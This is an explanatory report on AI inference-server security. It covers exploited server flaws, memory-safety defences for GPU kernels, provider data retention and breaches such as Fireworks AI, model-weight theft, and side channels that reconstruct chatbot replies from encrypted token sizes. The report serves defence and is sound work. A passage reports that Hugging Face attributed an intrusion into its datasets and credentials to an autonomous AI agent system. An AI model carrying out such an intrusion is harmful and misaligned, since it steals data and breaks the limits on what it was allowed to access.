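The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) describes the Langflow flaw added to CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2026 as an origin validation error, meaning the server doesn't properly check where a request comes from. The flaw added in August was code injection. An attacker could exploit it without logging in by combining several of Langflow's normal functions, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities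 to KEV* (2026).

Attackers were still trying to exploit the third flaw that summer. The security company OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-3248* lists 135 attempts from 17 networks in one week of August 2026. These attempts are direct evidence that attackers are interested in breaking into AI software, but they don't show how many real servers attackers took over.

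An attacker may not need a flaw when a server has no password. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can use its models at the owner's expense, and SentinelLABS found that nearly half of the servers it observed advertised the ability to use other software. Girnus and colleagues also found 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a database that stores text for language models to look up. They used a language model to sort a sample of the documents, and it labelled some as personal or company data. They warn against relying heavily on those labels, but anyone could read the documents. Unsafe deserialisation is a separate problem. Trend Micro's figures include 38 CVE records for it, but these count flaws, not attacks.

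There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker breaking into an AI server through a memory error. For Bleeding Llama, the evidence is thin and already old. *Ollama "Bleeding Llama" CVE-2026-7482*, a personal security digest by spbavarva, reported no confirmed exploitation in May 2026. For an almost identical Ollama flaw that CERT/CC published, Shodan's *CVE-2026-5757* lists an Exploit Prediction Scoring System score of 0.005, which is an estimated 0.5% chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw within 30 days. The score doesn't show whether anyone has already tried.

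Attackers do exploit memory errors in other products, so a general avoidance of such errors does not explain the shortage of known cases. CISA's catalogue includes memory corruption in products such as Microsoft Office. Singh and colleagues cite a Google estimate that 75% of the flaws attackers exploited before a fix existed involved memory safety. They also cite reports of attackers exploiting flaws in GPUs and other coprocessors to get past a system's defences.

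Attackers may currently have easier ways into AI servers, such as missing passwords and code injection flaws. If operators fix those problems, memory errors could become more attractive.

Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Bleeding Llama, for example, uses Ollama's normal functions and doesn't need to crash the server. The theft may leave little evidence unless the operator logs requests and notices an unfamiliar model leaving the server.

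## What prevents memory errors or limits the damage?

Memory errors are easiest to stop in the source code, before anyone runs the program. Developers never catch every error, so later defences are meant to keep the remaining ones from leading to theft or a takeover. These defences work inside the running program, on the GPU, or around the whole server.

### Checks before release

Two simple checks would have prevented most of the model-file flaws. The first, checked arithmetic, tests whether a sum or product fits its number format before the program uses it. GCC and Clang, two common C and C++ compilers, have built-in functions that do this. The second compares the size a file declares with the amount of data it supplies.

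A program needs both checked arithmetic and a size comparison. Checked arithmetic would not have stopped Bleeding Llama, because the arithmetic there was correct. A size comparison doesn't help when a program calculates a buffer's size from its own settings, as llama.cpp does for batches of tokens. Each check takes a few instructions per file, so speed is no reason to leave either out.

Fuzzing can show where a programmer forgot a check. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) pairs AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, with tools that check for memory errors as a CUDA program runs.

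A fuzzer finds only the errors that its inputs trigger. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) therefore presents SCuBA, a tool that looks for out-of-bounds accesses during compilation. SCuBA makes compilation take longer but doesn't slow the program when it runs.

### What a memory-safe language covers

A memory-safe language, such as Rust or Go, does much of this checking automatically. If the loader that multiplied 536,870,913 by 8 and got 8 were written in Rust, the product would still wrap round to 8 under the default settings for released programs. But Rust compares each position with the buffer's length, so the program would stop at the second record instead of overwriting other data. The malicious file would cause an outage, which is a much smaller problem than remote code execution.

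Rust also allows either one part of a program to change a piece of data or any number of parts to read it, but not both at once. The compiler would therefore reject a server in which one thread releases a model's vocabulary while another is still reading it, as happened in llama.cpp.

These guarantees don't cover code marked "unsafe" or libraries written in other languages. Bleeding Llama was in the one place where Ollama used Go's unsafe package, and vLLM's video flaw was in a C library underlying its Python code.

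Such guarantees have been hard to extend to GPU kernels. *GPU Offload in Rust* (2026) notes that rust-cuda, an existing way to write kernels in Rust, requires unsafe code in every kernel. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents cuTile Rust, an alternative from Nvidia and Hugging Face. cuTile Rust divides an output tensor into non-overlapping pieces and gives each piece to one small program on the GPU. In the paper's example, eight programs share an output of 1,024 numbers. Each can read all the inputs but write only to its own 128 numbers.

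In cuTile Rust's safe code, a program cannot write to another program's piece of the output. This prevents some errors that would otherwise produce wrong answers without a crash. In the paper's example of such an error, the programmer left one coordinate out of a kernel's write position, so several programs wrote different results to the same place. The kernel ran normally, but 98–99% of its output was wrong.

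Bounds still need checking while the program runs. Checking every access where it occurred made matrix multiplication take 17% longer and attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, 22% longer. The compiler can remove checks it proves unnecessary and do others before the kernel starts. In the attention kernel, it moved the four remaining checks out of a loop, so they run once instead of 256 times. These changes cut the extra time to about 0% for matrix multiplication and 2% for attention.

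Elibol and colleagues also tested Grout, an inference engine built with cuTile Rust. On an RTX 5090 GPU, it generated up to 170.9 tokens per second with a small Qwen3 model, compared with 164.3 for vLLM and 166.2 for SGLang. These results weaken the argument that safe kernels must be slow, but the tests used one request at a time, so they don't show how Grout would perform on a busy server.

Twenty-two of Grout's 25 kernels are entirely safe code, and the other three contain six unsafe lines in total. But Grout uses Nvidia's cuBLAS library for its large matrix multiplications, and Rust does not check that library. The safety guarantees also depend on the compiler and Nvidia's software being correct.

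### Protections in a running program

Stack canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation each make it harder to turn an overflow into control of a program. Newer processors and compilers add control-flow integrity, which checks where a program is about to jump. One version keeps a protected copy of each return address and stops the program if an overflow has changed the original. Control-flow integrity would not catch the changed permission number in the twelve-letter example, because the program never jumps to that number.

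Memory tagging can protect data too. On some Arm processors, each 16 bytes of memory carry a four-bit tag, and a program can reach those bytes only through an address with the same tag. An overflow into a neighbouring buffer with a different tag fails. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tags for a 32 KB buffer take up 1 KB. Tagging would not catch the overlong name, because the name and the permission number fit within the same 16 bytes and so share a tag.

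A sandbox also limits the damage by running risky code in a separate process with only the permissions it needs. A sandboxed video decoder receives one video and returns pixels. It cannot open other files or connect to the internet, and its memory and running time are limited. With a sandbox, the extra 1,555,200 bytes in the FFmpeg flaw would still have overwritten memory, but only the decoder's own. The server could then have rejected the video and started a new decoder.

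vLLM's usual division into processes doesn't provide this protection, because the API server that unpacks images also handles every user's text. Moving the decoder out has a cost. One frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes up about 6.2 MB at three bytes per pixel, and the server has to receive all of it from the other process. The server also has to check that the frame is the expected size, or the same overflow could occur there.

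A model loader can also run in a sandbox, and llama.cpp advises isolating unknown models for the same reason. The isolation software can have flaws too. Anthropic's (2026) public list of flaws that its AI models have found includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and a flaw in the container program runc that allowed writes to the host's files. An attacker would need such a flaw in addition to the one in the decoder or loader.

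### Three tools for GPU code

Once a GPU kernel starts, the CPU cannot monitor what it does, so CPU protections don't carry over to it. Early alternatives were far too slow for everyday use. Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs*, cite overflow detectors that made programs take up to 300 times as long. Newer tools make different compromises:

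| Tool | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer's memory checker | Access to memory that no buffer is using | Most access to the wrong buffer | Up to about 4 times the running time |
| GPUArmor | Nearly all access outside a buffer, and use-after-free | Errors within one buffer | 2.3% slowdown in simulation; negligible memory |
| WarpGuard | Corrupted return addresses and function addresses | Corrupted weights, prompts and answers | 800–928% slowdown in its main version |

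Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer is a developer tool that reports writes to invalid memory. If a write runs past the end of a buffer into a gap of released memory, the tool reports it. If another buffer starts exactly where the first one ends, the write lands in valid memory and the tool reports nothing.

In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the memory checker caught only 18 of 144 deliberate errors, with identical results on three GPUs. It missed all 28 overflows that stayed within a thread's local memory, where Guo and colleagues had found return addresses. Companion tools did better at narrower jobs, and one caught all four reads of memory that the program had never filled. The memory checker had caught 36 of 100 errors in the tests that Singh and colleagues wrote for CuFuzz, so its score depends heavily on which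 errors a test set includes. Neither score is an estimate of the share of real bugs it would catch, but a clean result is weak evidence that a kernel is safe.

GPUArmor, a design by Nvidia researchers, would add instructions to the GPU. When a program reserves a buffer, GPUArmor records its start, its size and a random tag, and puts the same tag in unused digits of the buffer's address. Before each access, the GPU checks that the position lies inside the buffer and that the tags match. After the program releases the buffer, its old address stops working unless a new buffer takes over the same memory and happens to have the same tag. With 126 usable tags, the chance of a match is 1 in 126, so GPUArmor catches 99.2% of attempts to use an old address after its memory has been reused.

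Looking up the record for every access could be slow, since some programs have more than 1,000 buffers. But each of the 28 kernels that Ibn Ziad and colleagues studied used fewer than eight at a time, so a tiny store of recent records was enough. cuCatch, a software-only tool with similar coverage, slowed the same kernels by 29% on average and needed 12.5% more memory. GPUArmor's 2.3% leaves out the overhead of the extra instructions, which the researchers estimated at under 5%.

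GPUArmor may be less useful for language models than these figures suggest. It treats a large block of memory as one buffer, even if the program divides it up. vLLM keeps the intermediate results of all current requests in a shared pool, so GPUArmor could miss an overflow from one user's part into another's. The researchers suggest connecting GPUArmor to the software that divides such blocks, but did not test this. Most of their 28 kernels came from scientific computing, and none came from a language model.

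WarpGuard acts after an overflow has happened. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how it adds checks to compiled kernels without needing their source code. When a function starts, WarpGuard records the function's return address, along with a code made with a secret key. Before the function returns, WarpGuard compares the address with this record and stops the kernel if they differ. It also checks function addresses against a list of permitted destinations when that list can be derived from the compiled code.

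WarpGuard stopped the corrupted jumps in all the test attacks on code it protected, including an adapted version of the return-address attack by Guo and colleagues. It would not detect an overflow that went directly into the weights. The main version runs 800–928% slower, so a one-second task takes nine to ten seconds, which is too slow for most chatbots. Nearly all the delay comes from the general-purpose tool that inserts the checks, and each part of the checking itself added less than 1.3%. Santos-Grueiro built a faster version, but it works only on reviewed kernels for one generation of GPUs.

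### Breaking the attack around the server

An operator usually can't rewrite an inference server or redesign a GPU, but can control who reaches the server and what it is allowed to do. Each of these measures interrupts an attack at a different step:

| What the attacker needs to do | What prevents it | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the server | A private network or firewall | LMCache's open port |
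| Get the server to process an input | A login that comes before any parsing | Model uploads to Ollama |
| Trigger the error | A prompt update, or switching off an unused feature | llama.cpp's RPC server |
| Reach other data from the faulty code | A separate process and an account with few permissions | Video decoding in vLLM |
| Send the data out | Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections | Bleeding Llama |

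Checking a user's access key before parsing their input limits who can exploit a parsing flaw, and this order mattered in vLLM's video flaw. A separate program in front of the server can do the check. The check does little against an attacker who is also a customer. The sparse-tensor flaw, for example, required only an ordinary account.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. An inference server rarely needs to run as root or change its own weight files. It also shouldn't hold passwords for unrelated services, since Bleeding Llama could expose any that were in its settings. Limiting outgoing connections would have made that attack harder to complete, because it relied on Ollama's publishing function. Operators who download models can allow connections only to the sites they download from.

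Updates remove the flaw itself, but only after the fix has reached a released version, then any product that includes the software, and finally the operator. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version, so an operator can have the latest release and still lack a fix that is already public. These gaps used to be very hard to find, but both attackers and defenders can now find them easily.

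### AI systems that find and fix bugs

PHOENIX is still the clearest evidence from AI software itself. Its reports led to 20 merged patches in PyTorch, though not all of them fixed memory errors. Much larger projects cover the ordinary libraries that AI systems depend on. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so they could secure their software first.

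Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

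The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and developers patched about three. Some of this gap is normal, because a patch always follows the report.

The published CVE records include memory errors in ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR, image libraries that an AI application might use to read uploads. None of them mentions an inference server, but Anthropic keeps the details of many flaws private until developers have had time to fix them.

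Most of the findings appear to be real. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2%, but 3,225 of the reports went to developers without that review. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. People can now check some of the findings against public CVE records, but the low patching rate remains a fair criticism.

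Reviewing vulnerability reports takes more time than many projects have. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI-written reports to curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, used to be full of invented functions and crashes. Now they are mostly accurate, but there are many more of them, and each takes hours or days to assess. They often describe ordinary bugs with no security risk, and they rarely include a fix. Curl's developers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that many projects facing this extra work lack reliable funding.

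Better filtering can help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Attaching an AI-written patch to each report would help only if the patch worked. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with the co-author of a study that found that half of the AI patches failed. The OpenAI model that patched 948 Linux flaws had a validation step, which may explain much of the difference in results.

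Operators face a similar burden. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one monthly update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. Hendrix and Faler also suggest that hurried patching contributed to a series of outages in November.

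### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders can search their code for flaws before releasing it, while attackers can't yet reach it. They can also get access to a new AI model before attackers do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Nvidia among the companies with early access and reports that Cloudflare and Mozilla each found hundreds of flaws in their own code. Once developers fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has updated, so they have to find another.

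The opposing argument is that attackers need only one flaw that an operator hasn't patched. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's view that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves less time to update. Anthropic describes a convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. That delay protects users less if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch. Ollama's users also faced this risk with Bleeding Llama.

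Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different servers. A cloud company that finds flaws in its own software and updates every machine within a day probably gains more than its attackers do. The owner of an Ollama server who never updates it gains nothing from new fixes, and attackers may use each fix to find the flaw it repairs. llama.cpp is in between, since its volunteers fix many flaws quickly but not all.

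TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans* argues that patching alone can no longer keep up and recommends protections that block exploitation before a patch exists. This advice is most useful to operators who update slowly. Firewalls, logins and sandboxes can protect them against flaws that nobody has reported yet, although none of these repairs the faulty code.

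## What can go wrong when a provider and its suppliers hold the data?

An inference server needs a prompt only until it has answered it. The company running the server often keeps the prompt much longer, so that users can reopen old conversations or staff can investigate abuse. An intruder may be able to get these stored copies with a stolen password, without exploiting a memory error.

### Where the copies go

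Suppose an employee uploads a contract to a chatbot and asks for a summary. Parts of the contract could end up in all of these places:

| Copy | Why a company keeps it | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and uploaded file | The user may return to them | The chatbot company and its cloud provider |
| Saved intermediate results (cache) | Reusing them saves computing time | The model host |
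| Abuse-monitoring log | Staff can look for forbidden uses | The model host |
| Error reports and usage statistics | Engineers can find faults | An analytics or logging company |
| Backup | The service can recover from a failure | A storage company |
| Training or rating sample | Developers can improve the model | The developer and a labelling firm, whose workers rate or annotate examples |

If the employee deletes the conversation, it disappears from the screen, but the provider and its suppliers delete their copies on their own schedules. Last night's backup still contains the contract until the storage company deletes or overwrites it.

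Some chatbot websites send users' text from the browser directly to outside companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms and traced each transfer of data to the user action that caused it. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent email addresses, which lets a tracker connect a conversation to a person. Encryption in transit doesn't prevent this, because the tracker's code runs inside the web page, where the text is readable.

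Labelling and training-data firms are another weak point. Mercor recruits experts to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software for sending requests to different companies' models. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data.

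### What the providers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic treat business customers differently from people with personal accounts. A business's own software sends prompts to a model through a connection called an API.

| Service | Normal retention | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, plus whatever particular features store | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Not by default |
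| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| Claude, personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Only if the user allows it; the data may then stay for up to five years |

The 30-day limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep abuse logs longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* makes exceptions for legal requirements and for enforcing the company's usage policy. Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if it had flagged the conversation as a violation.

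The five-year period dates from 2025, when Anthropic asked existing users of personal accounts to decide by October 8 whether it could train on their chats. Anthropic stores this data in de-identified form, but someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town may be easy to recognise even without a name.

Both companies also let authorised staff read some of the conversations when investigating suspected abuse, and OpenAI uses outside contractors for this too.

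A business can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after completing the request. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* limits this to qualifying organisations. OpenAI may also exclude some models, and it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review. The agreement binds only the provider that signs it, so a chatbot company can have zero retention with OpenAI and still store every conversation on its own servers.

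### An open database and a breached analytics firm

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz found it within minutes, according to Fortune (2025). The database held chat histories and internal data, and anyone who connected had full control, so they could have altered records as well as read them. Wiz counted more than a million log entries, some containing secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database within about an hour of being told, but Wiz suspected that others had found it first.

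The breach at Mixpanel that November exposed less and did not involve OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how developers used its API website. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the attackers got in with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel noticed on November 8. The attackers took names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. A criminal could still use the names and email addresses to send convincing messages that pretend to be from OpenAI.

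Mixpanel detected the breach 17 days before it sent OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI told users the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. It did not publish the number of people affected. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) originally described them as API users, but a December clarification added some ChatGPT users who had sent requests to the help centre or logged into the developer site.

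### Fireworks and its customers

The most important case of 2026 was at Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that on October 6 the company found someone misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings for some customers' evaluation jobs, which included keys to other services. Fireworks initially had no evidence that the intruder had seen customers' datasets or models. A month later it had found such evidence, and *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) lists "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts.

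By then there had been a second breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers compromised a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. On October 24 they went through that company to reach the machines and more customer data. A customer who had carefully checked Fireworks's security could still have lost data through the cloud company.

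Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks. An attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to open a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that the breach affected 149,346 people. The stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and images of driver's licences. The theft happened on October 7, one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Uber heard about it on October 9 and cut the connection. Uber's alerts had not gone off, probably because the attacker's login looked like normal use by a supplier.

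The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of its coding agents' work. David reports that some records still contained credentials. Those credentials led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's marketplace distributed the tampered version for about 11 hours. The leak therefore put other programmers' computers at risk, including those of people whose data Fireworks had never held.

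A hack of Fireworks AI compromised AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces on Notion, a workspace app. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the transcripts were unattributable. That makes them less useful to a thief, but also makes it harder for Notion to warn the people affected.

Zero retention may not have helped Notion. Fireworks's inference service keeps no prompts by default, and in November the company had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from it, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. But according to Greig, Notion also used Fireworks to classify data about how customers used its AI features. For a job like that, the provider has to hold a dataset at least until the job finishes. The transcripts probably came from that dataset, although neither company has confirmed this.

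Fireworks hired outside investigators, replaced credentials, restricted network access and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading some datasets themselves. It has not explained how the attackers got the first credentials. David cautions that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents.

Fireworks linked the October 6 breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the attackers may not have been looking for personal data. In this practice, called LLMjacking, the victim pays for the computing. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some organisations. A key stolen for this purpose may also give access to stored files.

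### Causes that keep recurring

DeepSeek's software worked, but someone had set it up insecurely, a mistake called a misconfiguration. The AI platform 302.ai made a similar mistake. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes an exposed storage area with 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The researchers who found it did not confirm any malicious access.

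Credential theft and supplier breaches often occur together. The Stack reports that attackers got into the web company Vercel through an outside AI tool that an employee had connected to a work Google account. In July 2026 an intruder reached internal datasets and several service credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system.

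None of the published explanations of these breaches involves a memory error. Memory errors can still do harm, and Fireworks's explanation is incomplete. But a customer choosing a provider should probably ask about passwords, storage settings and suppliers before asking which language the inference server is written in.

David recommends that customers limit the damage by giving each supplier a key that opens only what that supplier needs and works only from known networks, sending as little data as possible, and practising how to disconnect a supplier quickly. Quick disconnection would have helped Uber only if Fireworks had warned it sooner, because the theft happened two days before the warning.

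### When a court orders a provider to keep data

A lawsuit may force a provider to keep data it would normally delete, including data from users who aren't involved in the case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and argued that people who had used the chatbot to get around a paywall might delete theirs.

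On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers, almost none of whom had anything to do with the case. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers with zero retention. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

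OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to hold the data it had already set aside. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a de-identified sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and Judge Stein affirmed that decision in January 2026.

The publishers' lawyers had to keep the sample confidential, so this was very different from a public leak. But a court can always override a promise to delete data after 30 days. The best legal argument for zero retention is that a provider has nothing to preserve if it never stored the data.

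### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf.

A Dutch employer might put staff records into a workspace app, which sends them to a model host that rents GPUs from a cloud company. The employer is normally the controller and the app company its processor. The host and the cloud company are sub-processors if they handle the records on the others' instructions. The employer must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and must sign a contract with the app company. The app company needs the employer's authorisation to bring in the host, and must impose the same data-protection duties on it. If the host fails to meet them, the app company remains fully liable to the employer.

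A provider that uses the records for its own purposes, such as training a model it will sell to others, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Whether the provider trains on the records therefore affects legal responsibility as well as privacy. With a personal chatbot account, the provider is usually the controller from the start.

After a breach, each processor must notify the party it works for without undue delay. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours. In a long chain, small delays can add up to weeks before the employer's 72 hours begin. Notion, for example, first heard from Fireworks on November 2 but did not learn until November 6 that the attackers might have reached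 customer data.

People harmed by a violation can claim compensation from the controller. They can also claim from a processor, but only if it broke the rules for processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Any responsible party may have to pay the full amount and then recover the others' shares from them. The employer can't avoid its own duties by blaming a supplier three contracts away.

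### Stealing a model from someone else's machines

A company that runs its own model on rented machines also entrusts its weights to the host. Anyone who copies all the weights can run the model without paying for its training and remove its safeguards. The thief no longer needs the original server, so changing a password doesn't undo the theft.

The standard early analysis is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published at RAND, a US research institute, in 2024. They listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into data centres, and defined five security levels. The third level should withstand a criminal group or an insider, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. They concluded that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from governments.

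In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter security standard to what were then its strongest models. It designed the standard to stop criminal groups, but did not claim it would stop states that specifically targeted the company. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the models' weights, which works because the weights are so large. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. Copying it at 10 megabits per second would take about 31 hours, which gives the security team time to notice.

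The same limit protects a customised model less well. Many companies start from a public model and train only a small addition to it, called an adapter. A thief can download the public model legally and needs to copy only the adapter. A common type of adapter represents the changes to a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights with two narrow tables, for example 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. These two tables have 131,072 numbers in total, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in the full table. An adapter of that proportion for the 140 GB model would be about 1.1 GB and take 15 minutes to copy.

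For this reason, the "incomplete" weights taken from Fireworks could be worthless or valuable. Half the layers of a private model won't work on their own, but if the missing half is public, the thief may have all the valuable weights. Fireworks has not published enough detail to tell which is the case.

The intrusion at Hugging Face also makes RAND's levels look somewhat optimistic. RAND distinguished attackers partly by their staff and budget. If AI agents can do work that used to require a team of professionals, a small group may be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from a larger one. One intrusion is too little evidence to judge how far the levels have shifted, however. Hugging Face also found no evidence that the attacker had changed public models.

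### Do large providers still protect data better?

There is a good case that large providers protect data better than many small businesses would. A large provider can pay specialists to watch its systems day and night, and can install an urgent update across its machines without waiting for each customer. OpenAI says it uses layered controls, security testing and checks on its suppliers. That is the company's own account, but few small businesses could attempt the same. Many of those that run their own models seem to do much worse, judging by the thousands of outdated Ollama servers without passwords.

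The breaches don't refute this argument. We know about these cases because a breach occurred, and nobody has a matching count of breaches at companies that kept their AI processing in-house. DeepSeek and Fireworks were also young companies that had grown very quickly, so their record is weak evidence about the largest cloud providers.

But a shared provider can make breaches larger even if it makes them rarer. In an invented example, 100 companies each have a 5% chance of a breach per year on their own servers, while a shared provider has a 1% chance of a breach that affects them all. On their own servers, an average of five companies would suffer a breach each year. With the provider, the average falls to one, but all 100 would lose data together about once every 100 years on average. Real breaches often reach only some customers, as at Fireworks.

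The calculation also assumes that the company doesn't keep the data after sending it to the provider. Usually it keeps the original, so its own risk hardly changes and the provider's 1% is added to it. A provider with excellent security can still be worth the added risk if the company would otherwise have to run an inference server it can't maintain.

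## What do encrypted traffic and response times reveal?

Someone without access to a provider's machines or stored copies may still learn what a customer is discussing. Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of its messages. Other customers can't see that traffic, but they can time the server's replies to their own requests, and those times sometimes depend on what others have asked.

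The encryption methods that websites commonly use today lengthen each message by a constant amount, so an observer can work out the length of the original. This reveals little about an ordinary web page, but a chatbot usually streams its reply, so 200 tokens can travel as 200 messages, and an observer can see the size and timing of each. If the server sent the reply in one piece, an observer would learn only its total length and how long it took.

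### From message sizes to words

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, turned such sizes back into text. One of their examples is the sentence "I need more details about your rash." It has eight tokens, and most of them include the space before the word. Suppose each message carries one token plus 100 bytes of fixed information:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
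|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message size | 101 | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| Less 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

An observer can find the constant by opening an account and examining the messages they receive. At the time, ChatGPT resent the whole reply so far with every new token, so the sizes would have been 101, 106, 111, 119 and so on. The differences between consecutive sizes give the same token lengths.

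Token lengths alone don't determine the text. "I have many recipes using duck eggs" fits the same pattern if each word is one token. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to translate lengths into likely sentences. They trained it on GPT-4 replies so that it would learn the chatbot's stock phrases. A second model generated the later sentences, using the previous guess as context.

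"What Was Your Prompt? A Remote Keylogging Attack on AI Assistants" reports accurately reconstructing roughly the first sentence of 29% of replies and inferring the topic from that sentence for 55%. For whole replies, the topic figure fell to 38%, and only 0.27% of reconstructions matched letter for letter. The standard for a correct topic was lenient. One guess counted as a success said that alcohol harms sleep patterns, when the reply had said liver function. An eavesdropper could learn from that guess that someone was asking about alcohol, but not which health problem concerned them.

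The attack also worked on real traffic. The researchers identified the topic of the first sentence for 38% of ChatGPT replies in a browser, and for 36% at busy times, when the server sometimes grouped tokens. For Microsoft's Copilot, the figure fell from 41% to 30%. Eleven of the 16 services they examined exposed token lengths. The web company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each message.

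### Recognising a topic

An observer may be able to tell whether an encrypted conversation is about a particular subject without reading its text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) considers observers such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. Answering this yes-or-no question is easier than working out what the reply said, and the method can still work when a server groups tokens and hides their individual lengths.

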